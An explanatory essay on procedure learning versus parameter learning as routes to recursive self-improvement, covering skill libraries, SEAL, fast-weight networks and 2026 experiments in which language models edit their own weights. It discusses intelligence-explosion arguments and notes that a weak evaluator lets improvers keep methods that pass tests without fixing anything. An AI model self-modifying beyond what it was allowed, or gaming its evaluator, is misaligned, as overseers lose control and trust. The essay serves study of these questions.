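# Procedure learning and parameter learning as routes to self-improving AI

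## Basic terms for parameters, procedures and self-improvement

Parameter learning and procedure learning are two ways an AI system can improve. In parameter learning, training adjusts the numbers inside a model but doesn't change the structure that uses them. In procedure learning, the system finds a step-by-step method, stores it as a separate unit (such as a piece of code, a rule or a page of written instructions) and reuses it later. Most of the abilities of current AI systems come from parameter learning, but some researchers expect procedure learning to matter more for recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself. They reason that ways of thinking and learning are also procedures, so a system that can learn procedures might learn better ways to think and learn.

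### The parts of a learning system

Suppose an agent repairs computer programs. It receives a program and a test that the program fails. The agent reads the code, runs the test, edits a few lines, runs the test again, and continues until the test passes or time runs out.

An agent consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a trained neural network, in this case a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers (often billions of them) set by training. The base model alone cannot open a file or keep a note until the next day. It needs the scaffold for that, which is the code, prompts, tools, memory and stored procedures around it. Many papers call the scaffold a harness. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the parameters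 and Σ for the scaffold. Parameter learning changes only θ, while procedure learning in such an agent changes Σ and can leave θ unchanged. The agent's skill library is the store of procedures that it keeps and retrieves from.

Neither symbol covers the agent's temporary working state, such as the last error message or a half-finished plan, which the agent normally discards when the task ends. Much of what looks like learning happens in this state. The agent may try three wrong fixes, work out why they failed and improve the program with a fourth, but then start from nothing the next morning on a nearly identical bug because the agent itself has not improved. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, counting a revised output as lasting improvement of the agent only if the revision also changes something reusable in the model or the harness.

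The interpreter is whatever runs a stored procedure. The ordinary Python interpreter runs procedures written in Python and follows the code exactly, while the base model interprets written instructions and follows them more or less faithfully. The same page of debugging advice can therefore help one model a lot and another very little. So it matters whether an experiment used frozen weights, which are parameters that the experimenters held fixed while everything around them could change.

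That leaves the parts that do the improving. The improver proposes changes to the system and makes them. The evaluator decides whether a change stays, and it can be a proof, a test, a score or a person. Liu and colleagues fold the evaluator into the improver and write one round of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where X is the thing being changed, Φ is the feedback and I is the improver, all at round k. Keeping the evaluator separate is worth an extra word, because the two can fail separately. A clever improver with a sloppy test will fill the library with methods that pass the test and repair nothing. The small k on the I is easy to overlook, but it allows the improver itself to differ from one round to the next.

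Whether an agent has learned anything also depends on where we draw its boundary. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) discusses this choice for language models. If the boundary encloses only the model, a prompt built by the surrounding program is outside input, but if it encloses the whole workflow, the same prompt is a product of the system's own computation. Procedure learning counts as learning only under the wide boundary. Under the narrow one, a repair agent with frozen weights and ten thousand good debugging notes has learned nothing, even though it now fixes more bugs.

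### Three ways for the repair agent to get better

Developers can change the agent's weights by training its base model on records of repairs that ended in a passing test. This makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did right.

The agent can instead write down a debugging method. For example, after a long search for a bug, it might save a file with instructions to cut the failing input down until the failure disappears, put the last piece back, and look at the code that handles that piece. On the next bug, it retrieves the file and starts with that method, its weights unchanged.

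The agent can also change how it writes methods down. Suppose its instruction was to summarise what worked after every success, and this has filled the library with notes that each apply to only one program. The agent replaces the instruction with a stricter one, to save a method only after it has worked on two unrelated programs and to record where it failed. This doesn't make any bug easier to fix right away, but if the new instruction is good, the methods the agent saves from then on will be better.

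MetaSkill-Evolve is one system with this layered design. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes it as updating its task skills quickly and the "meta-skill" that controls the improvement pipeline more slowly. Ren and colleagues call a skill "object-level" if it acts on the task and "meta-level" if it acts on the agent's own configuration. Their "skill" is broader than "procedure" because it can also be stored in the weights. The case for procedure learning relies heavily on the fact that an instruction for writing methods, which is meta-level, can be stored in the same library and format as the methods written with it.

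The same change can look like self-programming or ordinary learning, depending on how a system is built. In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined two systems that run the same ten cognitive processes, meaning activities by which a system thinks or learns. One system has the processes built into its architecture. The other is a bare operating layer onto which somebody has loaded them as content. The same improvement to one of these processes then looks like self-programming in the first system and ordinary learning in the second. Goertzel therefore treated self-programming as a matter of degree. He defined that degree as how much the system learned about one of its features, multiplied by how much its intelligence depends on that feature.

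The repair agent is an awkward case of this kind because its scaffold is also a program. We would have to measure whether a debugging method it learned from other people's code also helps it debug its own scaffold. If so, a change aimed at the task has also improved the agent's ability to improve itself.

### Three grades of self-improvement

People use "self-improving AI" for at least three different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

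In the most modest sense, self-improvement means that a system performs better than before because of changes it made and kept. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines this for robots, requiring that the system's own process produce the changes, that no human modify the system in the meantime, that the final version outscore the original, and that the changes be grounded in real or simulated physics. Without the physics requirement, a repair agent that goes from fixing 40 of 100 bugs to fixing 55 by using notes it wrote itself would qualify.

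Recursive self-improvement also requires the improver itself to get better, so that later improvements come more easily. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this meaning to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "seed AI", which emphasized a system's capacity to improve over its performance on tasks. The robotics paper turns the idea into a controlled comparison in which the old and updated improvement processes each produce a successor from the same version of the system, with the same experience and budget. The updated process must produce the better successor. Sunehag measures the same thing by the work required. A successor shows "recursive gain" when it can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of successors.

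Other definitions are looser. The criterion in the survey of test-time intelligence is whether a change that the system kept alters how it produces the next improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) has a category called "recursive development", in which the system modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its updates. Taken literally, both require only a change to the improver, so a repair agent could satisfy either one with a new method-writing instruction that is no better than the old one. The comparison at equal budget would show the lack of improvement, which makes it the more useful standard.

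In accelerating self-improvement, the improver gains strength faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, so each round brings more than the one before. Only this kind of self-improvement is the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). The argument doesn't require one program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns feedback in technological development, which could also come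 from people, AI agents and automated tests working together.

A system can get better at improving itself without its progress accelerating. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero (the figures are illustrative). Each faster version does its optimising in less time, but there is less left to optimise. Whether gains accelerate depends on how fast the next improvement gets harder, which growth models try to capture. The entry on recursive self-improvement at the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI alignment research, does not address the possibility of shrinking gains. It says that once an agent can improve its ability to improve itself, each step will yield exponentially more than the last. That may happen,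 but it does not follow from the definition of recursive self-improvement.

Some writers define recursive self-improvement to include escaping diminishing returns. Yampolskiy describes a "truly" recursive system this way, and the self-optimising program would not qualify. Two people who agree on every experimental result can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement exists, because they define it differently.

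Conversely, accelerating progress does not by itself show that a system has become better at improving itself. Sunehag notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each comparable advance takes more work, because more people and machines join in. The code-hosting service GitHub reported 7.38 billion commits (saved code changes) in September 2026, more than five times the figure of a year earlier. That is a lot of extra work going into software, but it doesn't show whether any given system has become better at improving itself. If a thousand copies of the repair agent were run, its library would grow faster even though the instruction for writing methods stayed the same.

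Each grade of self-improvement needs its own evidence. A higher score on a set of bugs shows plain self-improvement. Showing that the improver got better takes a separate experiment, and showing acceleration takes a series of such experiments over many rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a review of the field, found good support for plain self-improvement, since systems can retain useful changes. It also found that systems can, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but it did not find reliably accelerating self-improvement.

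### Where the contrast comes from

The idea of a program that edits its own methods is old. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as objects that it could rewrite and test, although Ren and colleagues recount that it relied on its user to remove the bad ones. In the 2000s, designers of general AI made "procedure learning" a named component. Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* describes the Novamente Cognition Engine, an unfinished system that aimed at human-level intelligence and beyond. Its planned specialised units included ones for perception, language learning and procedure learning. Novamente represented facts as a weighted network and procedures as programs in a small language called Combo. It kept these programs separate from the process that executed them "in the manner of a programming language interpreter".

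The design notes for OpenCog, the open-source successor, went further. *Probabilistic Evolutionary Learning Overview*, which describes an evolutionary search for new programs, calls procedure learning "key to OCP intelligence" (OCP is the design's name). *Integrative Procedure Learning* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) defines the term as learning step-by-step procedures "for carrying out internal or external operations". The word "internal" matters most for self-improvement, because it means that a system's way of searching its own memory counts as a procedure, just as its way of fetching a ball does.

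Deep learning then put almost all learning into weights. A network trained to translate has no separate list of translation methods that anyone could edit, and whatever methods it has are spread across its parameters. The Alignment Forum entry records an older expectation that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems built for the purpose. The same sentence lists Cyc, a huge hand-coded project, as having the same trouble, so the objection was to systems that nobody had designed for self-improvement rather than to weights in particular. Good, for one, thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

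In the 2020s, language-model agents began to store procedures again, in skill libraries. Ren and colleagues give a plausible reason for this return. Earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, where almost every change is useless, whereas a language model can propose changes in natural language, which leaves far fewer candidates to try. Their survey also finds that changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to undo, while changes to the weights take more resources and have more stable and broader effects. Both kinds of learning now occur in the same agents, so researchers can hold one fixed and vary the other, which was hardly possible when the two belonged to rival schools.

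### A weak claim and a strong claim

Two claims about procedure learning are in circulation, and people who argue for one often get credit for the other.

The weak claim is that procedure learning is a step toward recursive self-improvement. An improver consists at least partly of procedures, so a system that can learn procedures has a way to change its own improver. Evidence for this claim would have to show that when a system learns procedures and uses them in its improver, its next improvements take fewer resources or are larger for the same resources. The weak claim allows for other ways to get a better improver. For example, training could change the repair agent's weights so that it writes better methods.

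The strong claim is that procedure learning is enough for recursive self-improvement, so an agent with frozen weights will achieve it if it can find, store and reuse procedures. This claim requires more conditions to hold than the weak claim does. New procedures must keep improving performance as the library of procedures grows, the frozen base model must be able to carry out every procedure in the library, and the evaluator must keep distinguishing real improvements from apparent ones. If any of these conditions fails, the strong claim is false, but the weak claim can still be true.

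The strong claim can also fail in a simpler way. Liu and colleagues observe that a process can keep producing better agents while its own update strategy stays fixed. For example, a repair agent might have an excellent library of debugging methods, all written under an instruction that it never revised. It would have learned many procedures, but its improver would be unchanged.

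## Parameter learning, and systems that direct their own training

Parameter learning usually means gradient descent. A training program measures how wrong a model's output is, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves all of them a little. Training a language model repeats this cycle with billions of parameters, but two are enough to show how it works.

### A gradient step in numbers

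Suppose a tiny model estimates how many minutes a bug will take to fix from the number of files involved. Its formula is

estimate = w × files + b

and its parameters start at w = 1 and b = 0. A bug in 2 files then takes 5 minutes. The model had estimated 2, so its error is 2 − 5 = −3. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is here the square of the error, so it is 9.

The gradient says how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. For a squared error it is twice the error, multiplied by whatever the formula multiplies that parameter by. That gives 2 × (−3) × 2 = −12 for w and 2 × (−3) × 1 = −6 for b. Both numbers are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of the gradient from each parameter. With a fraction (the "learning rate") of 0.05, the step is

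w = 1 − 0.05 × (−12) = 1.6
b = 0 − 0.05 × (−6) = 0.3

The new estimate for the same bug is 1.6 × 2 + 0.3 = 3.5 minutes, and the loss has dropped from 9 to 2.25. A second step brings the estimate to 4.25 minutes.

The same principle applies to a language model. Its output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the larger its loss.

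Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer to copy. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the repair agent opens every job in one of two ways: it either shrinks the failing input or starts editing code straight away. One parameter θ sets the probability of shrinking to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ = 0 means 50%. The agent happens to shrink the input, the repair passes its test, and the attempt earns a reward of 1. The simplest training rule, the policy gradient, adds to θ

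learning rate × reward × slope of the log-probability of what the agent did.

The slope is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises to 0.5, and the agent will shrink the input 62% of the time. If the repair had failed, the reward would have been 0 and θ would not have changed. This process requires no written debugging method and produces none. But the rule can only strengthen behavior that the agent already tries occasionally.

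In both examples, training changed only w, b and θ. People chose everything else, including the architecture (here, the formulas), the loss or reward, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes, and the data pipeline that determines which examples arrive and in what order. These choices make up much of the improver, and ordinary training doesn't change them. For this reason, Ren and colleagues class Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which got better with play but never changed how it learned, as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one.

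### Why one update touches many behaviours

Suppose a second bug, in 4 files, took 4 minutes. Before its first step, the tiny model estimates this time exactly, since 1 × 4 + 0 = 4. After the step, it estimates 1.6 × 4 + 0.3 = 6.7 minutes. The update improved the estimate for the first bug but worsened the estimate for the second, because both depend on the same w and b.

The model is large enough to get both bugs right. With w = −0.5 and b = 6, it gives 5 minutes for the first bug and 4 for the second. Training on the two together would approach those values, but nothing in training on the first bug alone pushes the parameters toward them.

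The same thing happens in large networks, where later updates overwrite what earlier ones taught. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples in with the new. This is easy when they have the whole dataset in advance, but harder for an agent that learns from a stream of jobs, because the set of old examples to revisit keeps growing. With billions of weights, it is also hard to predict which behaviours an update will disturb. By contrast, when the repair agent saves a new page of debugging advice, the other pages stay unchanged.

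Adapters are a partial remedy. An adapter is a small set of added weights that training changes while the original weights stay frozen. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while an adapter with B at 1,000 × 8 and A at 8 × 1,000 holds 16,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, and a developer can keep separate adapters for separate jobs.

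But while an adapter is switched on, it alters the output for every input that passes through W, and successive updates to one adapter can interfere with one another just as updates to W would. Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code*, put 10,000 factual corrections into models one after another. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, both in everyday use, ended up recalling at most 36.3% of them. They also pushed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, above 1,000, whereas Kim's own model started at about 46. An edit layer outside the trained network answered 99.9% of the corrected questions and left perplexity almost unchanged. Kim designed that layer, so the comparison may flatter it, and it stores facts, which are easier to keep apart than skills.

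### A model that writes its own training data

None of this says who has to run the training. Developers normally choose the data and settings, but a model can choose some of them too. The best-known demonstration is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built to let a model write its own fine-tuning material. They call that material a "self-edit". In their main experiment the model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to absorb short passages of text so that it could later answer questions about them from memory. One round goes like this:

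1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. The list is the self-edit.
2. An ordinary fine-tuning program trains a LoRA adapter on the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the self-edit's score.
4. The model does this five times for each of 50 passages, and the training program keeps the best self-edit for each passage.
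5. The program fine-tunes the model on those 50 winners, so that it writes more self-edits like them.

Steps 1 to 3 change what the model knows, while steps 4 and 5 change how well it prepares material for its own training. That outer loop uses the policy gradient from above, with "wrote this self-edit" in place of "shrank the failing input". If winning self-edits get a reward of 1 and losing ones get 0, the losing ones drop out of the sum, and what remains is plain fine-tuning on the winning ones. Zweiger and colleagues first tried more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms but found them unstable. Even the simple version takes a lot of compute, because scoring a self-edit means training and testing a model. One round took 750 short training runs and about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

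After two rounds, accuracy on questions about passages new to the model came out as follows.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own implications, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

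Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. In the single-passage column, training on the model's rewrites of the passage added 6.2 points, and teaching the model to write better ones added another 7.3. The second gain matters more here because it came from a weight change that made later weight changes work better. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better when trained on its own rewrites than when trained on data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds of teaching brought diminishing returns.

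In a second experiment, a small Llama model controlled its own training settings for visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning with only a few worked examples per puzzle. For each puzzle, the model chose which extra examples to generate (rotated or flipped copies, for instance), the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which tokens should count towards the loss. Before the outer loop, 20% of its choices led to a correct answer, and afterwards 72.5% did. Those percentages come from 5 attempts at each of 8 test puzzles, so they represent 8 and 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve under good settings, and a configuration designed by people solved all of them.

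SEAL lets the model change only part of the process that improves it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself, which could include rewriting the training algorithm. It notes that SEAL's self-edits are limited to training data and settings, which are fed to a fixed update rule. The evaluator was also fixed, since the questions and reference answers came with the dataset. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) still classify SEAL's updates as produced by the agent itself rather than by a separate teacher, which seems fair because the same model writes the material and learns from it. Because these updates change the weights, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, count them among those that can raise the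 limit on what a model can do.

SEAL also forgets earlier material. Zweiger and colleagues had the model update itself after each passage in a series, then retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, though it did not collapse. The adapters, chosen for efficiency, did not prevent this. The model was rewarded for writing material that teaches the new passage well, with no penalty for forgetting old ones. A reward that subtracts points for earlier questions the model can no longer answer might do better.

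### Networks that compute changes to their own weights

In SEAL, the model writes text and a separate training program changes the weights. An older line of research lets the network compute the weight changes directly. Ren and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, who originated much of this work, trace it to his "fast weight programmers" of 1991, in which a slow network learns by gradient descent to change the weights of a fast network while the system runs.

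Each write is an outer product, which a small case makes clear. Let the fast network be a 2 × 2 matrix of zeros. The slow network produces a key, (1, 0), and a value, (2, 3), and adds to the matrix every product of a value entry and a key entry:

| | key entry 1 | key entry 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **value entry 2** | 2 | 0 |
| **value entry 3** | 3 | 0 |

From then on, the input (1, 0) produces (2, 3), while the input (0, 1) still produces zeros. The fast network has learned an association in one addition, without computing a gradient. The output for (0, 1) did not change because the two keys are orthogonal, whereas overlapping keys would interfere with each other.

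In Schmidhuber's self-referential weight matrix of 1993, the network learns to change its own weights. It receives its errors or rewards as inputs, so it can respond to how well it is doing. Each change to the matrix can affect how the network makes the next one. In the improvement equation, where I acts on X, the improver and the thing it improves are no longer separate, because both are the same weights. Kazuki Irie and colleagues built a modern version in 2022, and Ren and colleagues report that later networks of this family learn their own algorithms for continual learning, which SEAL struggled with.

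So systems other than explicit code could already refer to themselves thirty years ago. But the matrices still depend on an outside optimiser to find starting weights from which self-modification helps. They are also hard to inspect, because the network changes its weights at every step of its input and nobody can tell from one of those changes what it was for.

### Editing weights without gradients

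In November 2026 several groups reported a third approach, in which a language model changes weights by reasoning about them, much as a programmer changes code. First, one model edited another. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without any training. The small model often repeated the same lines until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced this repetition to one direction in the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token on the way to its output) and altered 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total, to counteract it. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

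In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) checked the released logs and found the measurement solid, but described the edit as removing an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 93% to 33%, which accounts for the gain. Another small model, which rarely loops, hardly improved when Astra edited it. Each test budget also got only one run, and with half as many test passes MATH-500 reached only 14.1%.

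Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit amounts to a form of activation steering, an established technique for pushing a model's hidden states in a chosen direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) achieved the same result with a standard optimisation method that took minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. These are good objections to the claim that language models have a mysterious intuition about raw weights. They matter less for self-modification, because a system that applies a known technique to itself is still modifying itself.

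That happened within weeks, when *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights. The model received its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python session in which it could read and overwrite its weights but not use gradients or optimisers. It could also request up to 20 rounds of running itself. The most useful were paired tests, in which the edited and unedited versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds, so that any difference between them came from the edit. Before submitting an edit, the model got one more test, on practice problems that had been withheld from it.

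In eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, from about 57% to 64%, on 490 problems that no session had used. It only raised one kind of setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every layer that has one. Again, the gain came with fewer answers running out of tokens. In one earlier session the model had noted that about 80% of its practice answers hit the token limit, while 96% of those it finished were right, so ending answers sooner could make many more of them correct.

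Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' study started from the published weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The sessions were therefore eight attempts at the same improvement, and the last was the best. Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of the model in use after each session, and although the line only goes up, it doesn't show edits building on earlier edits.

Smaller models of the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The largest model experimented more carefully, measuring before it edited and undoing changes that its tests did not support.

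In a second test, which was harder to pass by luck, the experimenters made a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix and capped the extreme values, which brought the copy back to 33% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. Its repair to that matrix alone would have brought accuracy to 55%, but it also made unneeded repairs to 19 healthy matrices, which undid much of the recovery.

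In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the same group then had Qwen3.5-27B do chores in a text-based household, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent wasted nearly half its steps on the test tasks by deliberating until it reached a 512-token limit without naming an action. Between stretches of work, it had a "night" in which it studied its record and could edit its weights.

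On the night that produced a lasting change, the agent compared its hidden states in short replies and in cut-off ones, and took the difference as a direction u. Edits to two late layers did nothing. An edit to layer 16 seemed to make replies longer, so the agent reversed its sign and made it stronger. The edit it kept changed one of the network's 1,184 tensors (blocks of weights):

W ← W + 10uuᵀW

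When u has length 1, this multiplies the component of the layer's output along u by eleven and leaves the rest unchanged. If u pointed along the first coordinate, an output of (0.2, 5) would become (2.2, 5). The agent then ran a test on 256 reserved tasks to confirm the effect, and the share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points. On held-out tasks, the share fell by 6.4 points, and the agent completed 45.2% of tasks, up from 41.6%.

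Such an edit is a line of algebra and a list of the tensors it changes, so a person can read it, test it alone and remove it. Ordinary training can also be undone by restoring an old copy of the model, but that discards everything the model has learned since. Reading an edit is much easier than predicting its effects. After its one-tensor edit, the agent completed 60% of the tasks more often and 29% less often. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, found that current models lack the precision to patch weights without damaging other behavior. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a successful edit by search, without understanding much about the network. The household agent's run of failed layers and a reversed sign do look like guided search, but the reserved tasks protected it from keeping a lucky result.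 On the fourth night, it withdrew an edit that had shown gains in its own practice tests but none on the reserved tasks.

Unlike the mathematics sessions, each night started from the weights that the previous one had left. Fan and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement "by construction", but nobody has shown that it meets the stricter standard, under which the improver itself has to get better. The agent kept one edit in four nights, and that edit made it quicker to act in a kitchen. On the third night the improved agent did the editing, and it found nothing worth keeping. The experiment does show that an agent can diagnose a fault in its own behaviour and change its own weights to reduce it without adding procedures to a library, so parameter learning does not rule out self-modification.

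## How a reusable procedure is found, stored and called

An edited weight affects every input that passes through it, but a stored procedure does nothing until the agent calls it, so the agent needs a way to tell when the procedure applies. It also needs to know when to stop. Without a stopping condition, an agent that shrinks a failing input to find a bug may keep shrinking it long after the bug is obvious. A usable procedure therefore includes a condition for starting, the steps, and a condition for stopping.

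### The parts of a procedure

The repair agent's debugging method might look like this in its library:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Start | A test fails on a long input, and the error message doesn't name the faulty line |
| Steps | Remove a piece of the input and rerun the test. If it still fails, leave the piece out; otherwise put it back. When nothing more will come out, read the code that handles what is left |
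| Stop | The agent has found the faulty line or has used 20 test runs |

Reinforcement learning researchers settled on this form in the 1990s. In 1999, Richard Sutton and colleagues defined an "option" as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy that picks actions while it runs, and β is the condition for ending it. An option lets an agent make one decision in place of many. For example, a repair agent that chooses to shrink the input might run fifteen tests before it reconsiders its overall plan.

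Language-model agents now use the same triple. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, build it into what they call a Skill-MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task: its states, the available actions, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A Skill-MDP adds a pool of skills, Ω. The probability that the agent in state s picks skill ω and then takes action a is

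μ(ω | s, Ω) × π_LLM(a | s, ω)

where μ is the rule for choosing skills and π_LLM is the frozen language model with the chosen skill in its prompt. If μ picks the shrinking skill 80% of the time and the model then reruns the test 90% of the time, the agent does both 72% of the time. It chooses a new skill only when the current one has ended.

The structure is the same as in 1999, but the three parts are now English text that a language model interprets. This allows conditions that nobody could write out as a list of states. One skill in Mi and colleagues' experiments applies whenever an action has to respect known rules or earlier feedback. The agent proposes an action, checks it against those rules, and revises it until nothing conflicts. In a simulated kitchen, the agent needed a tomato from a closed fridge. Without the skill, it tried to take the tomato, and the simulator rejected the action.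 With the skill, it opened the fridge first, although the skill's text never mentions fridges. However, the model can misjudge whether a condition holds.

A library also needs some bookkeeping that the options framework left out. Li (2026) describes a fuller record in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers on skills that change over time. Each procedure has an interface (a name, inputs and outputs) through which other procedures can call it, a way to revise it, a test that a version must pass to enter the library, and a note of which version replaced which. Li distinguishes skills from ordinary tools by their history, so a Python function is a tool if a developer supplies it and a skill if the agent wrote it, tested it and keeps revising it.

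### Searching for a program that meets a goal

The most general way to get a procedure is to specify what it should achieve and search for a program that achieves it. OpenCog's design notes call this specification-based procedure learning. The specification is a predicate that takes a candidate program and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how well the program fits, which makes it what evolutionary computing calls a fitness function. For a program S that should serve a goal G, the score is

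F(S) = PredictiveImplicationLink (ExOutLink S) G

F(S) measures how strongly running S is associated with G coming true shortly afterwards. Suppose G is a passing test, and on average the repair agent's tests pass within the next minute 15% of the time. If they pass after 60% of the runs of program A but only 15% of the runs of program B, then A should get a high score and B a low one.

This score can mislead because it is based on a correlation. A program that tidies the code after a repair would score well, since passing tests tend to follow it, even though it repairs nothing. Running the candidates at random times would expose the mistake.

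The candidate programs are trees in the Combo language, and MOSES, an algorithm from Moshe Looks's 2006 doctoral thesis, searches among them. Simple evolutionary search makes random changes to the best programs so far. MOSES is an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, so it builds a statistical model of what the good programs have in common and draws new candidates from that model. If nine of the ten best debugging programs run the test before editing anything, most of the next batch will too, and the search can concentrate on the parts where the best programs still differ.

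OpenCog reserves evolutionary search for finding procedures that are more fundamentally new, because its other methods mostly derive a procedure from a few existing ones. The search can also use the system's logical reasoning to remember what worked in earlier searches. Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues (2011) call this kind of help between different kinds of learning "cognitive synergy" in *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning*. Goertzel's description of Novamente, which used the same programs and search as OpenCog, includes a pool of procedures that are ready to run when their input conditions hold.

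Practical results have been modest. Novamente's developers taught a simulated humanoid simple behaviours such as playing fetch and tag. Longer procedures are much harder to find because every added symbol multiplies the number of candidates. With 20 possible symbols, there are 8,000 sequences of length three and about 10 trillion of length ten. A statistical model of good programs narrows the search only once some candidates score better than others.

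### Turning a solved problem into a rule

Often the agent doesn't need to search, because it has already solved the problem slowly and only has to save the result. Soar and ACT-R, two cognitive architectures (designs for a complete mind), do this automatically. In both, if-then rules act on a small working memory. Researchers use ACT-R mainly to model human thinking and Soar mainly to build general AI agents.

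ACT-R's method, production compilation, merges two rules that fire one after the other. Suppose the repair agent ran on ACT-R with these rules:

1. If there is an error message, ask long-term memory for its usual cause.
2. If memory returns a cause, look for that cause in the code.

The message reports an empty value, and memory returns "missing return statement". Compilation then produces a single rule: if the message reports an empty value, look for a missing return statement. The new rule needs no memory lookup because it already contains the answer.

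*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that the new rule starts with a low utility, a number that influences which rule ACT-R selects, so ACT-R keeps using the original pair of rules at first. Each time ACT-R compiles the same rule again, its utility rises, and with enough repetitions it replaces the pair. A rule that came from a one-off coincidence will rarely be compiled often enough to do so.

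Soar learns by resolving impasses, which are situations where its existing rules don't settle what to do next. Suppose the repair agent could either read the log or rerun the test, and has no rule for choosing between them. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace for reasoning about the obstacle. There the agent works out that it should read the log because the log will show the failing line. Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, traces which rules and facts led to that result and combines them into one new rule: if a test has failed and there is a log, read the log before rerunning the test. The next time, the impasse doesn't arise. Unlike ACT-R, Soar can use the new rule straight away, and the rule can summarise any number of reasoning steps instead of two.

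Chunking is convenient for teaching. The Soar agent in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) learns new verbs from an instructor. Chunking stores how to carry out each verb, so the agent can use it again immediately.

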